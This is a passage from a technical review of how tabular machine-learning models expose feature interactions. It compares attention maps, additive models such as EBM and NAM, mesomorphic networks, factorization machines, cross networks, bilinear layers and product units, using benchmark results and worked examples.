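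Attention between features was much less informative. Single heads had an average AUC of about 0.51, and the best reached 0.65. Li, Al Jorf and colleagues then trained a logistic regression on the weights of all six heads, using the true edges as labels. Its AUC was between 0.60 and 0.68 in every layer. Averaging the heads therefore hides some information about these edges, but even this supervised regression recovered them poorly.

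The linear models in this test contain no interactions, because each target is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise. Attention still identified the causes with an AUC of up to 0.98, so it shows which features matter, whether or not they interact.

*Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (Hu and Ghelichi, 2026) found the same kind of pattern in tables with two informative features and six random ones. By TabPFN's last layer, the attention heat map had two bright columns, because the informative features received most of the attention from every feature, including the random ones. The two informative features stayed at the top of the ranking even when the researchers added random features up to a total of 512. The heat map is an accurate measure of importance, but if it were read as a map of pairs, it would join each of the six random features to both informative ones, creating 12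 false edges. Bright columns like these could also explain FT-Transformer's stable but inconsistent scores, since they would match the true graph only if the important features had many edges.

*TabPFN-Wide* (2025) uses attention only to rank features, by averaging the attention weights between each feature and the label. It notes that attention maps can vary substantially across rows, heads and layers.

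Depth also makes attention harder to interpret, because after the first layer each vector already contains information from other features. In *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), attention scores reflected little of the causal structure that deep transformers had learned, but were much more accurate in single-layer transformers.

### What the edge-recovery test leaves open

The true graphs in the test were dependence graphs, which can have edges between features that do not interact. In the normally distributed datasets, the best prediction of any variable from the others is a weighted sum, so a correct interaction map would be empty. BDgraph's near-perfect scores there show that it recovers dependence when the data fit its assumptions. The causal datasets contain products, but their graphs also join features that do not interact. For example, only x₁ and x₂ interact in (x₁x₂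 + x₃²)/3, but the dependence graph joins all three features. The test therefore refutes the claim that these matrices recover dependence graphs, but it does not measure how well they recover interactions. Nothing in the results suggests that they would do better at that.

The graphs were also small, with ten variables and no categories or missing nodes. Dubbeldam and colleagues agree that such graphs may not represent real tables, but argue that networks that fail on simple graphs are unlikely to succeed on those with 100 or more variables. They don't treat attention as a full explanation of a model, and expect only that unrelated features will have lower weights than related ones. Many developers of these networks claim at least that much when they present a heat map as an explanation.

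### A graph network designed to be read

Alkhatib, Ennadir and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Tabular Data*, avoid learned edges. Their network, IGNNet, uses the correlations between features as fixed edge weights and normally drops any weaker than 0.2. Each node gives most of the weight, 70 to 90 percent on average, to its own vector, so that it continues to represent its own feature. After six rounds of message passing, the network reduces each node to a single number gᵢ and computes

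prediction = link(Σ wᵢgᵢ)

where the link function converts the sum to a probability. The product wᵢgᵢ is feature i's contribution. On 35 datasets, IGNNet predicted about as well as boosted trees, and its contributions were close to the features' Shapley values.

The contributions show how much each feature's node adds, but not which features interact, because gᵢ also depends on the node's neighbours. IGNNet's graph guarantees that two features don't interact if no path of edges connects them, since no node can then depend on both and their effects on the sum are additive. But because the edges are correlations, the graph can also exclude real interactions. If a and b are independent and no path connects them, IGNNet cannot represent the product ab, however much data it has.

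### Training a network to output the graph

If a loss on the target does not reward a correct graph, the obvious remedy is to add a term for the graph to the loss. Table2Graph adds a training term that encourages it to explore different graphs, but the paper still compares the learned graph with the true one only by eye.

*Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) takes a more direct approach, training a second network, a decoder, to predict the causal graph from the hidden values of a frozen TabPFN v2. The decoder learned from synthetic tables with known graphs, using a loss that penalised wrong edges and cycles in the predicted graph. The researchers tested it on 500 new tables with 5 to 20 features. Half the rows in each table came from simulated experiments that set some variables artificially, which makes causes easier to identify.

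The decoder outperformed several traditional methods and had an AUC close to that of AVICI, a network built specifically to find causal graphs. Its precision fell as the number of features grew. The middle layers of TabPFN worked best. A randomly initialised TabPFN gave worse results, so the pretrained model's hidden values contain information about the graph. However, as with any probe, this does not show that TabPFN uses the information to make predictions.

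In *TabCausal* (2026), the graph is the network's only output. The network's layers alternate between attention across features and attention across rows, and a final step computes a probability for every possible arrow from one column to another. The graph describes the table, so it cannot show how a lender's existing model combines the columns. It also leaves out the interactions in the table itself. The correct graph has the same three arrows, from a, b and c to y, whether y = ab + c or y = a + b + c.

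## What is gained and lost by allowing only interactions that can be plotted?

A model does not need a separate interaction map if its formula already is one. Some models predict with a sum of one-feature curves and two-feature surfaces:

prediction = link(β + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ))

Here β is a constant, and the link function converts the sum to a probability where necessary. Statisticians call the version with only curves a generalized additive model (GAM) and the version with surfaces a GA²M. Two features can interact in the sum only if the model has a surface for them. An analyst can draw each curve as a line and each surface as a heat map, then work out any prediction by adding the plotted values. For ab + c, one heat map of ab and one line for c describe the model completely. The lender's four features would need four lines and at most six heat maps.

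### How the models choose their pairs

The best-known model of this kind is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), developed at Microsoft Research. It builds its curves and surfaces from small boosted trees. It fits the curves first, then ranks pairs of features with the FAST algorithm, which estimates how much a surface for each pair would reduce the remaining errors. If the target is ab + c and the features are independent, the curves leave an error of (a − mean of a)(b − mean of b), which only a surface for a and b can reduce.

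Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, argues that FAST may give low priority to pairs whose features have little effect alone. But if the outcome is the XOR of two features, the curves explain none of it, so the whole effect remains for FAST to find. In Krishnamoorthy's own tests on three synthetic datasets built around such pairs, EBM did only slightly worse than a method designed to find them, with AUCs of 0.956, 0.970 and 0.904 compared with 0.960, 0.978 and 0.907.

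Neural versions replace the trees with small networks. A neural additive model (NAM) has one MLP per feature, each with a single input, and trains them all together. To include interactions, it adds a two-input MLP for every pair, so it does not choose pairs at all. A neural basis model (NBM) shares one network among all the features. This network turns any feature value into, say, 100 numbers hₖ, and each feature has its own weights for adding them up:

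fᵢ(xᵢ) = Σₖ wᵢₖ hₖ(xᵢ)

A second shared network does the same for all the pairs. GAMI-Net (Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto, 2020) has a separate network for each curve and surface. Like EBM, it trains the curves first, then fits the surfaces to the remaining errors.

### Thousands of possible surfaces

A hundred features form 4,950 pairs. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues, 2026) uses networks of about 6,700 parameters for each curve or surface, so a NAM with every pair would have about 34 million. With more than 100 features, such models ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte graphics processor. Sharing a network, as an NBM does, reduces the number of parameters but not the computation. At 500 features, an NBM with all pairs has 25 million parameters instead of the NAM's 850 million, but each prediction takes 9.7 billion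 multiplications instead of 0.85 billion.

One solution is to fix the number of curves and surfaces in advance and let training choose their features. Each input to a curve or surface starts as a weighted average of all the features. For example, with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on a = 2, b = 3 and c = 1, the input is 2.1. Over the first 4,000 training steps, a falling "temperature" pushes one feature's weight towards 1 and the others towards 0. Each input then becomes a single feature, here a, so an analyst can name the two features each surface uses. Using 500 curves and 500 surfaces reduces a NAM for 500 features from 850 million parameters to 7.5 million.

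Kishimoto and colleagues tested this on six datasets too large for the versions that include all pairs. The table gives the share of cases each model classified correctly.

| Dataset (features) | NAM, 500 curves | NAM, 500 curves and 500 surfaces | MLP | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR (561) | 0.988 | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.991 |
| ISOLET (617) | 0.958 | 0.965 | 0.966 | 0.957 |
| Fashion-MNIST (784) | 0.860 | 0.895 | 0.910 | 0.898 |
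| Epsilon (2,000) | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.897 | 0.884 |
| Guillermo (4,296) | 0.780 | 0.801 | 0.774 | 0.820 |
| Gisette (5,000) | 0.968 | 0.961 | 0.973 | 0.971 |

Surfaces helped most on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and on Guillermo. The lower score on Gisette varied widely between training runs, and the corresponding NBM reached 0.976. Choosing features during training also worked better than choosing them beforehand by how informative each one alone is about the outcome. With 50 curves on Fashion-MNIST, accuracy was 0.820 when features were chosen during training and 0.567 when they were chosen beforehand, though choosing them beforehand worked slightly better on Guillermo.

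These results show that 500 surfaces can be enough to predict well, even on Guillermo, which has 9.2 million pairs. We can't tell whether the model finds the right pairs, because nobody knows the true interactions in these datasets. The formula also allows two surfaces to use the same pair, or one surface to use the same feature twice. Few people would read 500 heat maps. A smaller model with 50 curves and 50 surfaces still reached 0.791 on Guillermo, but it was clearly worse on most of the other datasets. Kishimoto and colleagues note that the advantages fade below 100 features, where it is feasible to include every pair. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using a foundation model to select the pairs instead.

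### How to read a surface

A surface can contain main effects, so its plot may be misleading. A model could represent ab + c with the surface ab + 5a, the curve −5a and the curve c. Its predictions would be correct, but the curve for a would slope downwards, as if a higher monthly instalment lowered the total repaid. Purification moves the main effects out of the surface and into the curves. If b is 3 on average and independent of a, the purified curve for a rises by 3 for each unit of a. Purification is practical even for a neural surface, because the surface has only two inputs and the analyst can compute its values on a grid.

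Even a purified surface may be too complicated to understand. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that the surfaces of EBM and similar models have such irregular contours and sharp local fluctuations that practitioners cannot check them against what they know. Koike's alternative allows only one simple shape, a lopsided bell. On six datasets, its accuracy was comparable to that of ordinary GAMs and approached that of GA²Ms, so the simpler shape sacrificed some accuracy.

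Krishnamoorthy's count of the parts that a reviewer would have to inspect supports Koike's concern. Across 40 datasets, EBM had an average of 3,273 table cells, about as many as the 3,415 leaves in LightGBM, a boosted-tree program not usually considered interpretable. The comparison is rough, as Krishnamoorthy acknowledges, because cells in a heat map are easier to read than leaves scattered over hundreds of trees.

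### What a three-way product loses

A GA²M has no term for an interaction among three features. How much this omission matters depends on the data, as with the product of two features. Suppose a, b and c are independent, each with mean m and variance 1, and the target is abc. The target's variance is (m² + 1)³ − m⁶, of which the three-way interaction contributes 1.

| Mean of each feature | Total variance | Share lost without the three-way term |
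|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 7 | 14% |
| 3 | 271 | 0.4% |

When the mean is 0, the best curves and surfaces are all flat, so the model predicts the same value for everyone. When the mean is 3, the model predicts almost perfectly, but its heat maps don't show that a third feature changes each pair's interaction.

The middle row also describes three yes-or-no features that are each 1 half the time, because rescaling them does not change the shares. Their product is 1 if all three are 1 and 0 otherwise. The best GA²M predicts 0.875 in the first case and either 0.125 or −0.125 in the others. A lender could still use the model to separate the riskiest applicants from the rest, but it would give different scores to applicants with the same risk.

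Krishnamoorthy included a dataset like the first row, in which the outcome depended on the parity of two groups of three features (whether each group had an odd or even number of 1s). EBM did no better than chance, and neither did LightGBM or XGBoost, even though they can use three-way interactions (all six models tested had AUCs of 0.50 to 0.52). Trees are built one split at a time, and here no single split helps. A model that can use an interaction may therefore still fail to learn it, and in such cases restricting the model to pairs doesn't hurt performance.

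The cost can also be real, as it was on the bike rental data when Tsang and colleagues limited their block-structured network to pairs.

### Curves plus an unrestricted transformer

Another option is to plot the curves and leave the interactions unrestricted. Thielmann, Reuter and Säfken (2025), in *Beyond Black-Box Predictions*, did this with NAMformer, a version of the FT-Transformer. Its prediction, before any link function, is

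β + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + G(x₁, …, xₙ)

Each fⱼ is a one-layer network whose input is a single feature's embedding before attention has mixed it with the others, so its output depends on that feature alone. G is the output of the whole transformer and can contain interactions of any order.

G could also absorb every main effect and leave the curves flat. To discourage this, training drops random terms from the sum, each with a probability of 0.1 in the experiments. When G is missing, the curves have to predict the target by themselves. Thielmann and colleagues give a proof that each curve approaches the average outcome at a given value of its feature. The proof uses the cases where dropout removes every term except that curve. With eight features and independent dropout, this happens about once in 110 million draws, so it can hardly influence training. The bound in the proof is useful only under the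 assumption that the error is spread evenly over the dropout patterns.

The experiments are better evidence. Thielmann and colleagues generated data from a sum of one-feature curves plus the product of all the features, and measured how well each model recovered the curves. With nine features, NAMformer explained on average 76 to 83 percent of the curves' variation, depending on how it encoded the numbers, while NAM explained 51 percent and EBM 33 percent. On real data, NAMformer also predicted about as well as the FT-Transformer overall. When each model was tuned separately, NAMformer's error was lower on two of four regression datasets and about 30 percent higher on the other two.

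For ab + c, however, NAMformer would show only the curve for c and the average effects of a and b. The interaction would be inside G. Thielmann and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not show pairs such as longitude and latitude separately, and suggest adding small networks for them. G may also contain more than interactions. If two features are correlated and each curve matches the average outcome, the curves count their shared effect twice, so G includes a correction for the excess.

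### A separate linear model for each row

A mesomorphic network allows any interaction but presents each prediction as a weighted sum. *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data* (Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka, 2024) introduced the design. A deep network reads the row and outputs one weight for each feature, plus an intercept w₀:

prediction = w₀(x) + Σ wⱼ(x) xⱼ

The product wⱼxⱼ is feature j's contribution. Across 35 classification datasets, Kadra and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between their model and either CatBoost or an ordinary network of the same design, and they described the explanations as a "free lunch".

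But the formula does not determine the weights. For ab + c at a = 2, b = 3 and c = 1, all of these produce the correct output of 7:

| Choice of weights | Weight on a | Weight on b | Weight on c | Intercept | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b on a, nothing on b | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| a on b, nothing on a | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Slopes of the function | 3 | 2 | 1 | −6 | 12 |
| Everything on b | 0 | 2.33 | 0 | 0 | 2.33 |

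With the first choice, the explanation for this row is 3a + c. It looks additive and gives b no weight, although b determines the 3. For a row with b = 5, the explanation is 5a + c. The interaction is in how the weight on a changes with b, and the deep network computes that weight in its hidden layers. So the interaction is implicit again, and the analyst still has the original problem of finding out how the weight on a depends on the other features.

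The original training method makes the weights even less reliable. It penalises the sum of their absolute values (an L1 penalty), which favours the last choice in the table because that choice has the smallest sum. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) identifies this flaw and adds a second penalty. During training, the new method uses a row's weights to predict the network's output at points between that row and its neighbours, and the penalty is the average squared error of these predictions. At a = 2.5, b = 3 and c = 1, for example, the output is 8.5. The slopes predict 7.5 + 6 + 1 − 6 = 8.5, while putting everything on b still predicts 7, so the new penalty favours the slopes.

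Hammer and colleagues tested this on 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, where the slope for x₁ is 1 + x₂ and so differs between rows. For one arbitrarily chosen row, the results with an MLP were as follows:

| | True slope | Original network | Revised network |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.667 | −0.005 | 0.656 |
| x₂ | 0.905 | 0.009 | 0.913 |

Both networks predicted almost equally well, with errors close to the minimum the noise allowed. The original put nearly everything into the intercept, which makes it look as though neither feature matters. The revised network also did better in tests on other functions, but two of the three functions were additive or linear, so these tests provide little evidence about interactions.

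With correct slopes, an analyst can test whether a and b interact by changing b alone and seeing whether the slope for a changes. This is the mixed derivative again, and it takes an extra experiment for each pair of features. Comparing the weights of ordinary rows is not enough, because the slope for a can vary between rows without any interaction. In y = a² + c, for example, it varies only because a does. Hammer and colleagues acknowledge that weights tied to single features make interactions difficult to disentangle.

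A method from October 2026 gets its row-wise weights from a foundation model instead. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, call it TICL³. For classification, it works as follows:

1. The foundation model TabICLv2 predicts class probabilities for each training row without seeing that row's label.
2. A linear model, shared by the whole table, learns to reproduce these probabilities.
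3. For a new row, TICL³ finds the 400 training rows with the most similar hidden values in TabICLv2.
4. A second linear model learns to correct the shared model's errors on those rows, with more weight on the most similar ones.
5. The sum of the two linear models gives the prediction, after a step that turns the scores into probabilities.

If the target is ab + c, the weight on a would be about 3 in a neighbourhood where b is close to 3, as in a mesomorphic network that outputs slopes. Eisenberg and colleagues warn that the weights do not show how features affect the choice of neighbours or the fitted weights, so a feature with a weight of zero can still influence the prediction. On ten datasets, the row-specific correction raised accuracy from 76.1 to 89.9 percent. Most of the method's gain over a plain linear model therefore comes from letting the weights differ between rows, and those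 differences reflect both interactions and curved main effects.

TICL³ also had trouble finding the features that generated the outcome. In four synthetic tasks where these features varied between rows, its F1 score averaged 0.54, even though it was given the number of features to select. That was the best average among the interpretable predictors in the test, but separate explanation methods applied to TabICLv2 scored higher on three of the four tasks and nearly tied with it on the first.

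### How much accuracy do the restrictions cost?

Many researchers deny that interpretability has to reduce accuracy on tabular data. Krishnamoorthy cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who has argued that people making high-stakes decisions often don't have to give up accuracy to get a model they can understand. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes EBM as completely interpretable and comparable to XGBoost and random forests. Some recent comparisons agree. On Krishnamoorthy's 24 real datasets, the average AUC was 0.908 for both EBM and XGBoost and 0.909 for LightGBM. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.843 for EBM and 0.844 for both CatBoost and TabICL, all within a margin of 0.005 set in advance. EBM scored the 88,413 people in the test set in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL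 took 19 minutes.

EBM does less well on large benchmarks. In the 2025 edition of *TabArena*, it had an Elo score of 1292 after tuning and ensembling, compared with 1569 for RealMLP and 1532 for LightGBM. RealMLP should therefore beat it on about five datasets in six. The leaders have since moved further ahead. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) gives the top model a score of 1998, although scores from different years are not strictly comparable.

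Eisenberg and colleagues' 2026 results show how large the differences in accuracy are, which Elo scores do not. The table gives average accuracy on four collections of classification datasets, with at most 1,600 training rows each.

| Collection (datasets) | TabICLv2 | TICL³ | CatBoost | EBM | NAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 (69) | 0.872 | 0.856 | 0.849 | 0.840 | 0.827 |
| TabArena-Lite (38) | 0.880 | 0.877 | 0.866 | 0.865 | 0.859 |
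| TALENT (181) | 0.830 | 0.817 | 0.799 | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| BeyondArena (98) | 0.839 | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.825 | 0.808 |

When results are weighted by the number of datasets, EBM was 1.1 percentage points behind CatBoost and 3.5 behind TabICLv2. The gap was wider for numerical targets. On 119 TALENT regression datasets, EBM's average error was 0.60 standard deviations of the target, compared with 0.54 for CatBoost and 0.48 for TabICLv2. TICL³ was only 1.1 points less accurate than TabICLv2, but it lacks the fixed map that EBM provides.

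The two sides are therefore often comparing EBM with different models. EBM is nearly as accurate as boosted trees on many tables, and the claim that it loses no accuracy was easier to defend when those trees were the best models available. Foundation models have raised the standard, especially on small tables like those in Eisenberg and colleagues' tests. Leaving out larger interactions can't fully explain EBM's gap to them, since CatBoost has no such restriction and also trails them. Software limits may explain some of the gap. In Kishimoto and colleagues' comparison, EBM could use pairs only for regression and two-class problems, so on tables with more classes it may have been limited to single-feature curves.

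*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that GAMs lose performance on datasets dominated by high-order interactions but remain competitive on tables, particularly small ones. Revised mesomorphic networks had an average AUC of 0.818 across seven datasets, close to CatBoost's 0.829. But logistic regression, which has no interactions, averaged 0.820, so these datasets were a poor test of whether a model can use interactions.

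Some researchers prefer to keep the unrestricted model and explain it afterwards. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the unrestricted model had an AUC of 0.917 and a GAM made of smooth curves had 0.900. The study turns explanations into predictors to measure how much of the model they capture, and finds that they lose little on its datasets. It concludes that an accurate model with separate explanations performs well. But these predictors are sums of one-feature curves, so even an explanation that scored well would not show which features interact.

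## Can a network multiply features in a way that its weights reveal?

The only interaction in ab + c is the product of a and b. An MLP has to approximate this product with many ReLU units, but some other networks have multiplication built in. If the multiplication acts directly on the columns, an analyst can read the strength of each product from the weights.

### Factorization machines

A regression can include a product term for every pair of features. But if a table's categories become 10,000 one-hot columns, there are 49,995,000 pairs, and most of them rarely or never occur together. Rendle (2010), in *Factorization Machines*, replaced the separate coefficients with a short list of numbers, pᵢ, for each column:

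F(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ (pᵢ · pⱼ) xᵢxⱼ

The second sum runs over all pairs. The dot product pᵢ · pⱼ multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results. With ten numbers per column, the pairs need 100,000 parameters instead of 50 million. For ab + c, one number per feature is enough. We can set p to 1 for a and b and to 0 for c, and give c a separate weight w of 1.

A factorization machine gives each feature a list of numbers and uses the dot product of two features' lists as the coefficient of their product. These coefficients can be read directly, but when the lists are short, they can't all be set independently. Suppose the true function is ab + bc. With one number per feature, all three numbers must be nonzero, so the model also contains a false product, ac. With two numbers per feature, the lists (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) for a, b and c give the correct coefficients of 1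 for ab, 1 for bc and 0 for ac. A factorization machine also assigns a coefficient to pairs that never occur together in the data. This helps it predict new combinations, but the coefficient doesn't show whether any row contained the pair.

Making the map sparse is also hard. Atarashi, Oyama and Kurihara (2020), in *Factorization Machines with Regularization for Sparse Feature Interactions*, applied two existing penalties to random lists for 200 features. Whatever the strength of the penalty, the map tended to contain either all 19,900 pairs or none. The penalties shrink the lists, but a pair disappears only if its dot product is exactly zero, which usually requires removing one of the features. For each position in the lists, Atarashi and colleagues' own penalty adds up the absolute values across all features and squares the total. Squaring makes the penalty larger when features share a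 position, so features whose interaction isn't needed end up using different positions. On synthetic data, this penalty selected the relevant interactions, while the existing penalties did not.

### Cross networks

*Deep & Cross Network for Ad Click Predictions* (2017) introduced layers that multiply the original inputs by a weighted sum of the current values. Each layer adds one to the number of features that can be multiplied together, so one layer can multiply two features and two layers can multiply three. In the original design, each layer has only one list of weights. *xDeepFM* (2018) shows that, without constants, such a network can only output the input list multiplied by a single number. With one layer, the prediction is therefore a product of two weighted sums, which cannot equal ab + cd.

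The later version, DCN V2, has a full matrix of weights:

h(new) = x ⊙ (Wh + k) + h

Here x is the list of inputs, h is the current list (equal to x in the first layer), k is a list of constants, and ⊙ multiplies two lists element by element. If W's only nonzero weight is in the row for a and the column for b, the layer adds a product ab to the position for a.

TensorFlow's tutorial *Deep & Cross Network (DCN)* tests a cross layer on made-up data about a customer's country and past purchases of bananas and cookbooks. The formula behind the data multiplies bananas by cookbooks with a coefficient of 3.1, and country by bananas with a coefficient of 0.1. The cross layer had 16 parameters and an error of 0.0068, compared with 0.1095 for a ReLU network with 166,401 parameters. A heat map of |W| clearly showed the strong interaction between bananas and cookbooks. The comparison favors the cross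 layer, because the formula has exactly the form that the layer can represent, and the tutorial trained both models at the same untuned learning rate.

The heat map can also mislead. If the output weights are v, the coefficient of ab is v_a W_ab + v_b W_ba, so it depends on two entries of W and on their signs. If both output weights are 1 and the two entries are 3 and −3, they cancel and the model contains no ab term, but the heat map shows two dark cells.

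In the tutorial's example with real film ratings, each feature has an embedding of 32 numbers, so each pair has a block of 1,024 weights. TensorFlow summarizes each block as the square root of the sum of its squared weights and notes that this assumes embeddings of similar scale. The ordinary hidden layers after the cross layer can add or cancel interactions, so W does not describe the whole network. The cross layer reduced the error only from 0.939 to 0.933.

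Large recommendation systems still use cross networks. To save computation, engineers often replace W with a low-rank approximation, which first compresses the values into a shorter list. *DCN^2* (2025) reports that repeating this compression in every layer loses information, and instead uses full matrices with fewer layers.

### The matrix of a bilinear layer

A bilinear layer computes two weighted sums for each hidden unit and multiplies them:

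g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

It has no ReLU or other activation function. If w and v are one unit's two lists of weights, the unit outputs (w · x)(v · x), which contains the product xᵢxⱼ with coefficient wᵢvⱼ + wⱼvᵢ. Placing half of this coefficient in row i, column j and the other half in row j, column i gives a symmetric matrix. Multiplying each unit's matrix by its output weight and adding them up gives one matrix Q for the whole prediction:

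F(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Qᵢⱼ xᵢxⱼ

The diagonal of Q contains the coefficients of squares, such as a². To include main effects and constants, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, add an extra input that always equals 1. For ab + c, the matrix is then:

| | a | b | c | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
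| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Twice the entry for a and b is 1, which is the coefficient of ab. The four-point contrast for raising both features by one unit is also 1, whatever the starting point.

Detecting interactions from Q avoids two problems of detecting them from MLP weights. First, doubling W and halving V changes the weights but not Q. Second, interactions that cancel between units also cancel in Q, because its entries keep their signs. For example, if one unit computes (a + b)² and another computes (a − b)², their entries for a and b are 1 and −1, which add up to 0. The sum of the two units is 2a² + 2b², which is additive. Q is also the only symmetric matrix that gives the function, as long as the inputs can vary freely, which one-hot codes cannot.

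If each feature has its own embedding, Q has a block for each pair of features. Multiplying a block by the embeddings of its two features gives a surface over those features, which the analyst can plot. A single bilinear layer on top of these embeddings is therefore an additive model with a surface for every pair.

For inputs with too many pairs to read, Pearce and colleagues split Q into eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix only stretches or flips, and its eigenvalue is the factor. The part of the matrix for a and b has two:

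Q × (1, 1) = 0.5 × (1, 1)

Q × (1, −1) = −0.5 × (1, −1)

The eigenvalues are 0.5 and −0.5, along a + b and a − b. After scaling the eigenvectors to length 1, the function is a sum of squares weighted by the eigenvalues:

ab = 0.5 × ((a + b)/√2)² − 0.5 × ((a − b)/√2)²

At a = 2 and b = 3, this is 6.25 − 0.25 = 6. ReLU units can also build the product from the same two squares, but here an analyst can calculate those squares directly from the weights.

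Eigenvectors don't reliably show which columns interact. In 2a² + 2b², every direction is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2, so software could return a + b and a − b even though a and b don't interact. The entries of Q do show which columns interact, and an analyst can read every entry because a typical table has only a few dozen columns.

### What decomposition found in images and text

Pearce and colleagues tested the method on images and text, not tables. A picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, which form 306,936 pairs, so eigenvectors are much more useful there. Each eigenvector is a picture with positive and negative regions. The top eigenvectors for the digit 5 respond to its upper stroke in different positions, and the next ones respond to its lower curve. In their earlier paper, they kept only ten eigenvectors per digit and lost less than 1 percent in accuracy. The top eigenvectors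 were also similar between training runs, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means the same direction.

Single eigenvectors can still be misleading. The top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 responded most strongly to pictures of 4s. A negative eigenvector, which detects horizontal lines in the middle of the picture, probably cancels this response.

One test used a known rule, in which a network had to output "true" if a picture resembled either one particular handwritten 1 or its photographic negative. The decomposition produced one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector matched the target picture. This is good evidence that the method can recover a rule from weights alone, but this rule suits the method unusually well because squaring gives the same result for a pattern and its negative.

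In a small language model trained on children's stories, Pearce and colleagues found products between directions for negation, such as "not", and directions for negative words, such as "bad". These products made positive words more likely. Two eigenvectors approximated this output with a correlation of 0.66. The researchers say they cherry-picked the example. The directions also came from a sparse autoencoder, so the products do not involve the model's original inputs.

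*Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (Nema, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why bilinear layers might learn separate components. If training starts from small weights and minimises the squared distance between Q and the true matrix, each component's strength changes only in response to its own error. But the derivation assumes that the learned components already point in the right directions, and training on a table minimises prediction errors rather than the distance between matrices. The experiments covered modular arithmetic and physical rotations rather than tables.

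### Product units

A product unit learns an exponent for each input:

y = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … = exp(w₁ log x₁ + w₂ log x₂ + …)

The second form turns multiplication into a weighted sum of logarithms, which can be trained in the usual way. Exponents of 1, 1 and 0 for a, b and c give ab. Exponents of 1 for the loan and −1 for income give their ratio, which is 15/42 ≈ 0.36 for the applicant who earns 42 thousand and wants to borrow 15 thousand. A bilinear layer cannot represent this ratio exactly. If the inputs are columns of positive numbers, any two columns with nonzero exponents interact, and the exponents describe the whole function.

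Li, Jaekel and Dellen (2026), in *Learning nonlinear interactions and cross-feature couplings with product-unit residual networks*, tested a deeper network built from such units. It works as follows:

1. An input layer turns the columns into a list of hidden values.
2. A block takes weighted sums of these values and makes them suitable for logarithms.
3. Product units multiply powers of the results.
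4. The block takes weighted sums of the products and adds them to its original input. This residual connection makes training more stable.
5. A second block repeats the process, and a final weighted sum gives the prediction.

Since zero and negative numbers have no real logarithm, the real-valued version applies ReLU and adds 1 before taking logs. For positive a and b, exponents of 1 then give (1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + a + b + ab instead of ab, so another part of the network has to subtract the main effects. The complex-valued version uses weights with a real and an imaginary part. Its exponents can make a unit's output oscillate as well as grow or shrink, which makes the network more flexible but the exponents harder to interpret.

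### The Friedman function

The study compared these networks with MLPs on a standard synthetic test, the Friedman function:

y = 10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅

The ten features are independent and lie between 0 and 1. The last five have no effect, and only x₁ and x₂ interact. Li and colleagues measured the average absolute four-point contrast for each of the 45 pairs, then calculated x₁ and x₂'s share of the total.

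| Network | Prediction error | Share of the true pair |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.170 | 31.0% |
| MLP with residual connections | 0.174 | 31.4% |
| Real-valued product units | 0.159 | 31.5% |
| Complex-valued MLP | 0.186 | 27.4% |
| Complex-valued product units | 0.078 | 60.7% |

The complex-valued product-unit network had 53.9 percent lower error than the MLP, and its share of interaction strength on the true pair was about twice the MLP's. The conference paper *Modeling Nonlinear Feature Interactions with Product-Unit Residual Networks* relied on maps of SHAP values and left to future work the stronger quantitative tests that these figures provide.

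In the MLP, the true pair has a 31 percent share and the other 69 percent is spread over 44 pairs, so the average false pair is still only about a twentieth as strong as the true one. The true pair ranked first in every run of every network. It was also about equally strong in all five networks, so the complex-valued product units reduced only the false interactions, to about 1/68 of the true one on average. The data had no noise, so any false interaction is also a prediction error, and a more accurate network could be expected to have fewer.

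The improvement required both multiplication and complex numbers. Real-valued product units had almost the same share as the MLP, and complex numbers without multiplication did not produce the improvement either. Li and colleagues suggest that size and phase together give a richer way to represent interactions.

They also checked whether the maps were stable by comparing the ten strongest pairs between training runs and between different samples of rows. They scored each comparison by dividing the number of pairs that the two lists share by the number that appear in either list.

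| Dataset | MLP, between runs | Complex product units, between runs | MLP, between samples | Complex product units, between samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Concrete strength | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| California housing | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

On the Friedman function, nine of the ten strongest pairs must be false, so the higher scores mostly mean that the network makes the same small errors each time. On California housing, the complex-valued product units had the least stable maps of the five networks from one training run to the next.

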